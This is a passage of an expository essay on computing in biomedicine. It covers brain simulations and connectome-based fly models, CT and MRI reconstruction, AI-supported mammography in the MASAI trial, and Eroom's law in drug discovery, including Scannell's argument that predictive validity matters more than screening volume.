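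Brain simulations have kept growing. In 2024 a group at Fudan University reported simulating 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The group based the connections between brain regions on scans of living people and, within those limits, connected individual neurons at random. In November 2025 a Japanese team and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It had nearly 10 million neurons, modeled in more detail than Fudan's, and 26 billion synapses, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The cell types and the links between regions came from measurements, but software again generated most of the individual connections. Around the same time, researchers in Jülich, Germany, reported that their new supercomputer JUPITER could run a simple network of 20 billion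 neurons, roughly the number in the human cortex.

None of these is a model of a particular brain, and the number of neurons is a poor guide to whether the simulation behaves like one. Simplified neurons take surprisingly little computing power to run. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need about 0.1 quadrillion operations per second, which a single modern graphics processor can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory. Four to eight processors with 288 gigabytes each would hold the model, although moving data between them would slow the simulation. A well-equipped university laboratory could buy that hardware, but nobody could give the simulation the right connections at the right strengths.

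### Why a wiring map does not fix behaviour

Allen and Greaves compared the problem to flight. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies, because one also has to know what the parts do. For neurons, the gap is easy to state. In a simple model, the input to neuron i is

input = Σ s × n × w × r

where the sum covers every neuron j that connects to it. Here n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, w is the strength of each synapse, and r is how fast j is firing. An electron microscope shows n. Software can estimate s from the appearance of the synapses, with some errors. The pictures contain only weak hints about w.

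Suppose a neuron has ten synapses from cell A, which excites it, and six from cell B, which inhibits it, and both fire at the same rate. If all the synapses are equally strong, the total is 10 − 6 = +4 and the neuron becomes more active. If B's synapses are twice as strong, the same wiring gives a total of 10 − 12 = −2 and the neuron goes quiet.

Simulating a brain would take more than the right connection strengths (w). A neuron's response to input depends on its ion channels, which Hodgkin and Huxley measured in one squid nerve fibre and nobody has measured in most cells of any brain. Dopamine and other chemical signals can change the behaviour of whole circuits within seconds, and synapses strengthen and weaken as an animal learns. Many neurons are also joined by gap junctions, direct electrical links that most connectomes record badly or not at all. Even in the worm, whose brain is unusually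 uniform, 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals.

### Fly models that predicted activity

In the fly, a simulation based on wiring alone has worked better than one would expect with so much missing. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled more than 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire map, using the measured n and the estimated s and giving every synapse the same strength w. They chose w so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum response in a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The simulated brain is silent until somebody stimulates it, and it has no gap junctions and no chemical signals beyond excitation and inhibition.

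The team then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to sugar, water and bitter tastes, which ones feeding depended on, and how the fly would clean its antennae. In experiments on real flies, 91% of 164 predictions were correct. The correct predictions included a new one, that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

Many of the predictions were yes-or-no, and a crude guess can also score well on those, so the 91% would be more informative with a baseline for comparison. Feeding and grooming also rely on fairly direct pathways from sensation to movement, where the wiring probably matters most. Shiu co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which describes the result favourably. The result is still strong evidence that a connectome contains a lot of usable information about what a brain does, and the simulation needed very little computing.

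Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) estimated the missing values instead of setting them all equal. Their model covers about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They kept the measured connections and used machine learning to adjust the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in clips from an animated film. They used no recordings of neurons in training, yet the model's cells responded much as their counterparts do in living flies, including the cells that react only to movement in one direction. When the researchers scrambled the connections or their signs, the match got much worse. The method depends on knowing what a circuit is for, which is easy to guess for part of an eye but not for most of the brain.

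A map can also reduce the number of experiments needed. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test by stimulating one cell and recording another. Only about 0.01% of those pairs share a synapse, so if cells without a synapse rarely affect each other directly, only about 2 million pairs are worth testing. That assumption may not hold, because neuropeptides in the worm can carry signals between neurons that share no synapse.

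In mammals, the best predictions so far come from recordings of neural activity. A neural network published alongside the MICrONS map in 2025 was trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex, without data on how the neurons were connected. It predicted how neurons would respond to new kinds of video, and it could adapt to another mouse after a short recording. Such a model is useful for choosing experiments, but it doesn't show how the circuit produces the responses.

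### A test on a microprocessor

More data may not be enough to understand a brain, even if it is enough to simulate one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. All of its 3,510 transistors and the connections between them are known. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the activity of every transistor.

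The researchers removed one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might destroy a small piece of brain. Some transistors were essential for Donkey Kong alone. They carry out a basic operation that this game needs and the others don't, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are responsible for Donkey Kong itself. The researchers also looked for transistors that responded to the brightness of the screen, for rhythms in the chip's overall activity, and for patterns shared by many transistors. They found many examples of all three, and these resembled published results about brains. None of these findings led to the explanation an engineer would give, in which some parts store numbers, others add them, and others decode instructions.

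Comparing brains to chips is a little unfair. Brains usually tolerate the loss of a single neuron, and studies of patients with larger injuries did correctly identify areas needed for speech and movement. But the experiment's result is hard to blame on too little data or computing, because Jonas and Kording had complete data on the chip and their simulation ran the games perfectly. The wiring was enough to build that simulation because every transistor follows the same simple, known rules. A simulated brain could work just as well and still not show neuroscientists how the brain works, although they could experiment on it much faster than on an animal.

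Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They want complete recordings, maps and chemical measurements from the same individual worm, fish or fly, to learn which details a model can leave out. They also want agreed tests, including tests of how a simulated brain responds when researchers stimulate or silence some of its neurons. As Myers complained in 2010, nobody can say how far along the work is without such tests.

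### What patients have gained

No known treatment has come from a connectome or a whole-brain simulation. The nearest candidate is a set of personalised models for people with epilepsy, produced by the Human Brain Project. Researchers combine a patient's brain scan with equations for the average activity of each region to estimate where the seizures start, with the aim of helping surgeons decide what to remove. A French trial, planned for 356 patients, was set up to test whether using the models leaves more people free of seizures.

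Brain-computer interfaces have done more. The speech implants mentioned at the start, which turn attempted speech into text, work roughly like this:

1. Surgeons place electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls the mouth and tongue. They pick up signals from at most a few hundred neurons.
2. The patient tries to say sentences shown on a screen, which gives the software examples of brain activity with the right answer attached.
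3. A neural network learns to estimate, many times a second, which speech sound the patient is attempting.
4. A language model turns the most likely sounds into the most likely words.

In 2024 doctors at the University of California, Davis, reported on a system that turned brain signals into words for a man whose speech ALS had made almost impossible to understand. After half an hour of training data, the system identified words from a list of 50 with 99.6% accuracy. With more training it reached 97.5% on a vocabulary of 125,000 words and stayed there for over eight months. He used it for more than 248 hours of conversation, at about 32 words a minute.

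Both the network and the language model need fast processors, and neither would have been practical in 2002. As with protein structure, the developers had examples with known answers and a clear measure of error, and they didn't have to understand how the brain produces language. The method requires surgery, which is a large part of why so few people have benefited. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had implanted its device in 12 people by September 2025.

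More than a million people have received the cochlear implant, an older and simpler device. A microphone picks up sound, and a small processor divides the sound into frequency bands and stimulates the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, which replace thousands of sensory cells. Most adults who receive an implant after losing their hearing can follow a conversation in a quiet room, although early critics thought the device was far too crude for anyone to understand speech. This usually takes some months of practice, as the brain learns to interpret the new signal.

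## Medical imaging: where computing reached patients directly

In an ordinary X-ray picture, everything between the X-ray tube and the film overlaps, and soft tissues such as brain and liver absorb X-rays so similarly that they are hard to tell apart. Computed tomography (CT) avoids both problems. A CT scanner sends X-ray beams through the body from many directions, and a computer must then calculate the picture of a thin slice of the body from how much of each beam was absorbed.

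### How a CT scanner calculates a picture

Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British music and electronics company EMI, built the first CT scanner for patients. Hounsfield (1979), in *Computed Medical Imaging*, his Nobel lecture, describes a slice as a mesh of small squares, each with an unknown absorption. Every beam gives the total for the squares it crosses:

total absorption = log(intensity going in / intensity coming out)

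Suppose a slice has four squares, with values of 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Each beam gives the total of the squares it crosses, so beams along the rows give 3 and 7, and beams down the columns give 4 and 6. But a slice with 2 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 5 in the bottom row would give the same four totals. A diagonal beam through the top left and bottom right squares tells the two slices apart, because it gives 5 for the first and 7 for the second. Real scanners use hundreds of angles for the same reason.

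Hounsfield solved a 3 × 3 grid by hand in late 1967 (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021, *How CT happened*). The first commercial scanner took 28,800 readings per slice to calculate values for an 80 × 80 grid of 6,400 squares. Its program started by assuming that the slice was all water and calculated what each beam would have measured. It compared this with the real reading, corrected the squares along the beam's path, and repeated the process.

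| Scanner | Time to scan | Time to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory machine, late 1960s | 9 days | 2.5 hours |
| First patient, October 1971 | 4 minutes per slice | 20 minutes per slice |
| First commercial model, 1973 | 5 minutes for two slices | 5 minutes for two slices |
| Current models | 0.25 to 0.5 seconds per rotation, up to 320 slices at once | Usually under a minute |

The times per slice for the first patient come from AuntMinnieEurope's *50 years of CT scanning approaches*. Air & Space Magazine's *Fifty Years Ago, the First CT Scan Let Doctors See Inside* gives totals of 30 minutes of scanning and 2.5 hours of computing, which match those times if her scan had seven or eight slices. The current scanning speeds come from the German cancer research centre DKFZ, and the calculation time comes from the manufacturer Philips. At 512 × 512 squares per slice, 320 slices contain 84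 million values, about 13,000 times as many as Hounsfield's single slice.

Lack of computing power was an obstacle at first. A group at Siemens had the same idea in 1967 and gave up, because no computer of the time could calculate a picture as sharp as X-ray film. Hounsfield accepted a much coarser picture, which still showed the first patient's brain tumour. For about six months his team had to take the data to a mainframe elsewhere in London and wait until the next day or longer for the images. Then minicomputers arrived, and EMI could put one in every scanner for less than a tenth of the scanner's cost. By 1979 about 1,000 hospitals had CT, far more than the 12 scanners EMI had estimated the whole world would need.

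More computing power has continued to help CT. Manufacturers replaced Hounsfield's repeated corrections with a faster, single-pass method, but it produces grainier images at low doses of radiation. Willemink and Noël (2018), in *The evolution of image reconstruction for CT*, date the commercial return of repeated correction to 2009, when computers became fast enough to use it on larger images. The remaining limit is physical, because graininess comes from the small number of X-ray photons that get through the body. Halving it by increasing radiation alone takes four times the dose.

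Patients benefited almost immediately. Before CT, doctors looked for brain tumours by draining the fluid around the brain and replacing it with air, which was painful and sometimes dangerous. CT also shows whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed, which doctors must know before giving a drug that dissolves clots. At one Boston hospital, 23% of the appendixes that surgeons removed in 1990 turned out to be healthy. By 2007, when nearly all these patients had a CT scan first, the figure was under 2%. However, a 2025 study projected that radiation from the 93 million CT examinations Americans had in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, although the projection extrapolates from people exposed to higher doses.

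Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also depends on calculation, but it uses no X-rays. Hydrogen nuclei in a magnetic field give off radio waves at a frequency proportional to the field's strength, about 42.6 megahertz per tesla. The scanner makes the field slightly stronger towards one side of the body, so a signal's frequency shows where it came from. The signals arrive mixed together, and a computer separates them with a Fourier transform, the same kind of mathematics that Kendrew's group used for myoglobin. Newer programs can reconstruct an image from a fraction of the usual measurements, which shortens the time a patient has to lie still.

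### Hinton's forecast

Computing an image is easier than interpreting one. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Ten years later there are more radiologists, and hospitals want to hire more. The United States had about 37,500 treating Medicare patients in 2023, and its training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to more than 400, even though the clinic uses AI extensively. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists reported that the number of consultant radiologists grew by 4.7% in 2024, while demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8%. The College put the shortage at 29% of the consultants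 needed.

By mid-2025 US regulators had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. But most do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible bleed in the brain, while a radiologist looking at the same scan has to notice anything that might be wrong. Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. In a 2013 study in Vancouver, they spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. With that split, even instant reading would make a radiologist at most 1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.6 times as productive, by the formula for speeding up one step of a process.

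A program can also do well at one hospital and badly at the next. In 2018 researchers in New York tested a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that it was less accurate on images from an outside hospital. Networks of this kind could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly and could use that to predict pneumonia, which was much more common at some hospitals than at others. A hospital that removes the radiologist also has to decide who is legally responsible for a missed cancer. Doctors also order more scans when scanning becomes quicker and cheaper.

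Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower forecast is more defensible, because there is now good evidence that in breast screening one radiologist with software can do at least as well as two without it.

### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Double reading is hard to keep up where breast radiologists are scarce, and most mammograms show no cancer. MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden, tested whether software could safely replace many second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

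Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how AI-supported reading worked:

1. A commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total.
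3. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first looked at the images without the marks, then switched them on.
4. The radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests. They could overrule the program, and often did. Of the roughly 1% of examinations it considered most suspicious, they called back only 39%.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers in each group. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

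| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, an increase too large to put down to chance, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 12% drop in interval cancers is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly met that limit. The AI group had fewer aggressive interval cancers, 43 compared with 59, but that gap could also be chance. The headline of ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026)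 is therefore too confident.

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, mostly because the trial's rules assigned 93% of the examinations to one reader instead of two. The important finding is that accuracy didn't suffer. The trial counted readings rather than hours, so it doesn't show exactly how much time the radiologists saved. It also used only one AI program and one make of mammography machine, and nearly all the radiologists were experienced.

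Studies elsewhere support this result, though their designs are weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women in Germany and reports about 18% more cancers found with AI. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the women screened with and without it may have differed in other ways. In Britain, *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload* (Pickover, 2026) reports a 10.4% increase in detection.

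### Why imaging moved faster than drugs

A doctor can ignore a scan or a risk score that looks wrong, but a drug acts directly on the body, so its maker has to find out what other effects it has. A wrong scan or score can still lead to a needless operation or a missed tumour if a radiologist doesn't catch the mistake first.

The answers are also easy to check. In MASAI, pathologists examined tissue from suspected cancers, and two years of follow-up revealed most of the cancers that screening had missed. Hospitals had been making such checks and storing the images for decades, so developers had plenty of training examples. The researchers say that Transpara's makers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. These images were a by-product of ordinary care, whereas developers of virtual cells have to pay for most of their data.

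AI software for breast cancer screening takes little effort to install. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started using it, which mostly means connecting a program to their existing computer systems.

Imaging technology also faces lighter approval requirements than new drugs do. EMI was taking orders for CT scanners 14 months after the first patient's scan, and US law didn't require a safety review of new medical devices until 1976. Makers of most AI programs for radiology now get them onto the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Few of these programs need the years of human trials that a new drug does.

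Light approval requirements can let software spread before anyone knows whether it helps patients, as happened with an earlier generation of mammography software. US regulators approved the first such program in 1998, Medicare soon paid extra for its use, and by 2008 radiologists used this kind of software on about three-quarters of mammograms. A study published in 2015 compared some 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. MASAI is valuable partly because it tested the newer software properly before most hospitals had bought it.

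### Whether finding more disease lengthens life

Some cancers grow so slowly that the person would die of something else before having symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and the patient gets the treatment and the worry without benefit. Survival statistics can hide this lack of benefit. If a woman would have learned of her cancer at 67 and died at 70, a scan that finds it at 63 raises her survival after diagnosis from three years to seven, even if she still dies at 70. Detecting harmless cancers raises average survival further, since nobody dies of them.

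South Korea is an extreme example. Many clinics there added a cheap ultrasound scan of the thyroid to routine check-ups, and the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 15-fold between 1993 and 2011. Deaths from the disease hardly changed. Most patients had their thyroid removed, and many need hormone tablets for life.

Breast screening prevents deaths but also causes overdiagnosis. An independent British panel estimated in 2012 that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from age 50 prevents about 43 deaths from breast cancer and leads to about 129 overdiagnoses. Better detection could prevent more deaths, and it could either reduce or increase overdiagnosis.

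MASAI can't yet show which. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard reading, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so the totals were 420 with AI and 355 without. The extra 65 probably include some cancers that a later screening would have found and some that would never have mattered. If all 65 were harmless, then excluding them, screening with AI found 273 of 355 cancers, or 77%, which is closer to the 74% for standard reading.

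Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes this as a sign of real benefit, but overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours without spread. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer, which has not invaded the surrounding tissue. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which usually grows slowly. The program also helped find 16 triple-negative cancers, a dangerous type, compared with 6 under standard reading. The next rounds of screening should help show whether AI mostly found cancers early. If it did, the number of cancers found in the standard group should catch up, and the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers.

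Scanning can lengthen life when it finds a deadly disease early enough to treat. In a US trial of about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers, one group had three yearly low-dose CT scans and the other had chest X-rays. The CT group had 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer and about 7% fewer deaths from all causes. Each scan took seconds, but the researchers had to wait years to count the deaths. The first participants joined in 2002, and the researchers announced the result in 2010.

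## Drug discovery became less productive as its tools improved

Between 1950 and 2010 drug companies acquired much better tools, but the number of new drugs produced per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell to about a hundredth of what it had been. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) contrasts this decline with several technical gains. Combinatorial chemistry, which makes large families of related molecules at once, let each chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many drug-like compounds per year. High-throughput screening, in which robots test compounds against a protein in tiny wells, made it ten times cheaper to test a collection of compounds. Calculating a protein's structure from X-ray data came to take less than a thousandth of the labour, and sequencing became faster.

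### Counting drugs and dollars

Jack Scannell and three colleagues described this fall in a 2012 paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, and named it Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. They counted the drugs with a new active ingredient that the US regulator, the FDA, approved each year, including biological medicines such as antibodies. They then divided this number by the inflation-adjusted research spending of the companies in the main US trade association. The result halved about every nine years, which over sixty years amounts to a fall of 2^(60/9), or about 100-fold.

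The spending figure is too low because it leaves out many smaller companies that don't belong to the association, while the drug count includes drugs from all companies. From 2004, the whole industry spent 30% to 40% more than the members did. That error is small compared with a factor of 100, and the choice of inflation index also made little difference.

Scannell's team also found the same pattern when they divided each year's approvals by spending from five years earlier, rather than the same year's spending, to allow for the time between research and approval. If spending grows at a steady rate, this change raises every point on the curve by the same factor and leaves the halving time unchanged.

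Most of the fall in drugs approved per dollar of R&D came from rising spending. In *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell notes that the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, with no downward trend. If approvals are steady, spending has to grow by about 8% a year above inflation for the ratio to halve every nine years.

### Four proposed causes

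The 2012 paper proposed four causes. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, a 2026 interview, Scannell said they were still broadly right for the period up to 2010.

He calls one of them the "better than the Beatles" problem. When a patent expires, other companies sell the same drug as a generic, often at about a tenth of the price of a new branded drug. A new drug for that disease has to beat the old one, just as a new band would have to be better than the Beatles if the Beatles' records were free and nobody tired of them. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and more than 90% today. Cheap generics are good for patients, but they push research towards diseases where drug companies have had the least success.

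Regulators also became more cautious. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, US law began to require proof that a drug was effective as well as safe. Later scandals led to more requirements, and regulators rarely dropped any. Scannell now thinks the 2012 paper placed too much of the blame on regulators, who mostly reflect what society expects. Few people would want to go back to the 1950s, when doctors experimented on patients with little oversight.

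Another cause was that companies hired more people and started more projects because they could afford to. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, whereas today it spends more on research than it earns in profit. Scannell suspects this habit has weakened since returns began to fall around 2000.

The remaining cause, which the paper calls the "basic research–brute force" bias, is the most relevant to computing. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and screening huge numbers of compounds would improve the odds that a drug works in people. This bias alone can explain why better tools didn't help, but not why costs rose a hundredfold. In later work on how companies test drug candidates, Scannell tries to explain that rise.

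### What has happened since 2010

The decline in productivity stopped at about the time Scannell's team described it, as Michael Ringel and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, summarise the finding as a decade of roughly stable costs. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled while that ratio stayed flat, so real spending has roughly doubled too.

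Writers who hope to reverse Eroom's law often describe it as still in force. OpenAI's policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) says development costs are still doubling every nine years. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, even cites Scannell for the claim that the decline has continued.

Some other measures look worse than Scannell's. According to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by nearly half in that time, so the real increase is about 50% if Deloitte didn't adjust for inflation. Deloitte sampled large companies, though, and much early research now happens in small ones. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report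 Finds Credible Signal* that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, while success rates held steady. But *The endless frontier?* (2020), which follows more than 50,000 projects from 1990 to 2017 and leaves out spending, finds that productivity had recently improved.

Ringel's team gave three reasons for the change. Companies used genetics to match drugs to the patients most likely to respond, worked more on rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and put more emphasis on finding out whether a drug worked and less on keeping its project moving. Much of the gain therefore came from drugs for small groups of patients. The average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, which the count of approvals doesn't show.

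### What a count of drugs leaves out

In Eroom's law, a drug for a few hundred people counts as much as one for diabetes, though their value can differ enormously. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* reports that 9% of the drugs in late development are expected to bring in about 70% of the projected sales. The average drug in that group would sell about 24 times as much as the average drug outside it. Deloitte puts the return on research spending at 7.0% for 2025, but at only 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs, which include the new weight-loss injections.

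Sales are a poor measure of a drug's health benefits, because they depend on prices and patents. A generic that costs pennies may save more lives than a new cancer drug. Years of healthy life would be the best output to count, but Scannell points out that nobody can measure them precisely. Doctors take decades to learn how best to use a drug, and surgery and diagnosis change in the meantime.

Approval also requires more evidence than it did in 1950, when a company didn't have to prove to the FDA that its drug worked. Part of the extra spending since then has paid for that evidence. This weakens the case that research itself became a hundred times less effective, but it doesn't show that exponentially better tools made drugs exponentially easier to find.

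### A search with an imperfect test

Scannell and Bosley treat drug discovery as a search through a very large number of candidates, few of which would work in patients. Companies can't try them all on people, so they use a cheaper test, such as an experiment on cells or mice, and develop the candidates that score best. The crucial quantity is the test's predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between a candidate's score and its later performance in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

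In their basic model, each candidate has a test score and a true clinical value, both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The company develops every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. A candidate is good if its true value exceeds a second threshold, which one in 100 candidates reaches in one version of the model and one in 100,000 in another. Scannell and Bosley calculate what share of the chosen candidates is good. Over much of the range they studied, raising ρ by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many candidates. In some cases it could make up for a hundredfold difference in the number tested.

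A simpler calculation shows why. This is an illustration with invented numbers, and it measures the average quality of the single best-scoring candidate instead of the share that is good. Suppose that

true value = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × luck

where luck stands for everything about the candidate that the test misses. Luck averages zero, even for the candidate with the highest score, because the score contains no information about it. If a company tests N candidates and picks the top scorer, then on average

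true value of the top scorer = ρ × (expected highest of N scores)

The highest score grows very slowly with the number of candidates, averaging 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for 100 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. Multiplying these by ρ gives the table below, again in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Predictive validity (ρ) | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
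|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.89 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a company that tests 10,000 candidates gets a value of 1.93. With a correlation of 0.4, it has to test about a million to do as well. Testing 100 candidates with a very good test gives a better result than testing a million with a mediocre one.

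The hundred-to-one ratio changes with the starting correlation. If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.8, testing about eight times as many candidates makes up for it, but a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 would take tens of trillions of candidates. Testing more candidates therefore helps most when a company already has a good test. Scannell and Bosley reach the same conclusion with their own measure. They also tried distributions other than the normal one and mostly got similar results.

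Several mediocre tests in a row are a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth of scores. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with what happens in patients, researchers have to screen 14 candidates for each good one they find. They have to screen 33 with two tests that each have a correlation of 0.7, and 70 with three tests at 0.6. Adding a second test can make the selection worse if its results correlate strongly with the first test's but only weakly with what happens in patients.

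Combining tests helps much more when they have different faults. If four tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and their errors are unrelated, their average has a correlation of about 0.66. If all four make the same errors, the average stays at 0.4. Scannell co-founded a company, Etheros, partly on this reasoning. Its compounds had protected nerve cells in a dozen blinded studies of different injuries and diseases in mice, rats, pigs and macaques. He considers each of these animal models unreliable but doubts that they are all wrong in the same way. The compounds have not yet been shown to work in patients.

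### Why the best tests fall out of use

The model helps explain Eroom's law only if the average test became worse. Scannell and Bosley suggest that this happened because companies stop using good tests once those tests have produced good drugs. Animal tests of stomach acid, for example, led to excellent ulcer drugs. Once these became cheap generics, companies had little reason to use the tests again. Tests that fail to find good drugs stay in use. Companies still use cancer cell lines that most people in the field consider inadequate, because the cancers remain uncured and nobody has anything clearly better.

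In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues support this with the history of antibacterial drugs. In the 1930s, companies tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals and found more useful drugs than they later found by screening about ten million compounds against bacterial proteins. One of the early drugs, Prontosil, becomes active only once the body breaks it down, so a screen against a bacterial protein would have missed it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since companies in the 1990s were looking for drugs that their predecessors hadn't already found.

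Hepatitis C is a better example because researchers changed the test for the same disease. The virus hardly grew in laboratory cells, but in 1999 researchers made replicons, pieces of its genetic material that copy themselves inside cells. Companies could then see which compounds stopped the copying. The best of the resulting drugs now cure more than 95% of patients who take them.

The claim that tests became worse overall is still a hypothesis. Scannell and colleagues acknowledge that predictive validity is almost impossible to measure directly, because companies only try candidates in patients if they have passed the earlier tests, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Even with a representative sample, telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take hundreds of candidates. Scannell and colleagues think that difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars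 for each drug entering Phase 1. Their account fits the history well, but explanations that put more weight on the rising cost of trials might too.

Scannell explains that companies don't invest heavily in better tests, despite their value, because the benefits are hard to keep. A company may spend years on a better model of a cancer and use it to find a promising target. Once the first results in patients are public, competitors can develop drugs against the same target without paying for the model. A new molecule, by contrast, comes with a strong patent. In universities, researchers rarely build a career on carefully testing whether a mouse model resembles the human disease.

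Companies also tend to measure the wrong thing. Scannell told Lubroth that standard financial models give each stage of development a fixed chance of success, without asking how good the decisions are. He prefers to write

chance of passing = (share good × pass rate of good drugs) + (share bad × pass rate of bad drugs)

Suppose 10% of a company's candidates are good, and its test passes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Then 44% of candidates pass, and 18% of those are good. With a better test that still passes 80% of the good ones but only 20% of the bad ones, 26% of candidates pass, and 31% of those are good. A manager who wants as many candidates as possible to move forward would choose the worse test.

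Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development worldwide rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, while annual US approvals only about doubled. The count includes approved drugs that companies are testing for new uses, and a change in data collection probably inflated the 2025 figure.

### Whether AI repeats the brute-force mistake

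AI can multiply the number of candidates a company tests, or it can make the tests more valid. The first is easier. Suppose a program predicts the result of a laboratory test with a correlation of 0.9, and the test itself has a correlation of 0.4 with what happens in patients. If the program's errors are unrelated to the patients, its own predictive validity is

0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

The program's validity of 0.36 is slightly lower than the laboratory test's, but the program can screen far more candidates. In the earlier illustration, using it on a million candidates gives a value of 0.36 × 4.86 = 1.75, compared with 1.54 for testing 10,000 in the laboratory. Screening more candidates therefore helps, but raising the laboratory test's validity to 0.5 would give 1.93 with the same 10,000 candidates and no AI. A program trained on that better test would reach 2.19 with a million candidates.

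Scannell takes much the same view. He told Lubroth that training AI on poor biological models just "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He thinks some AI companies have chosen their experiments because they are easy to automate, not because they resemble human disease. But he thinks quality and quantity together are very powerful, and he is enthusiastic about companies that start with good human data and use AI to get more out of it, such as Noetik, which trains models on patients' tumour tissue. He advises some of the other companies he praises, so he isn't a neutral judge of them.

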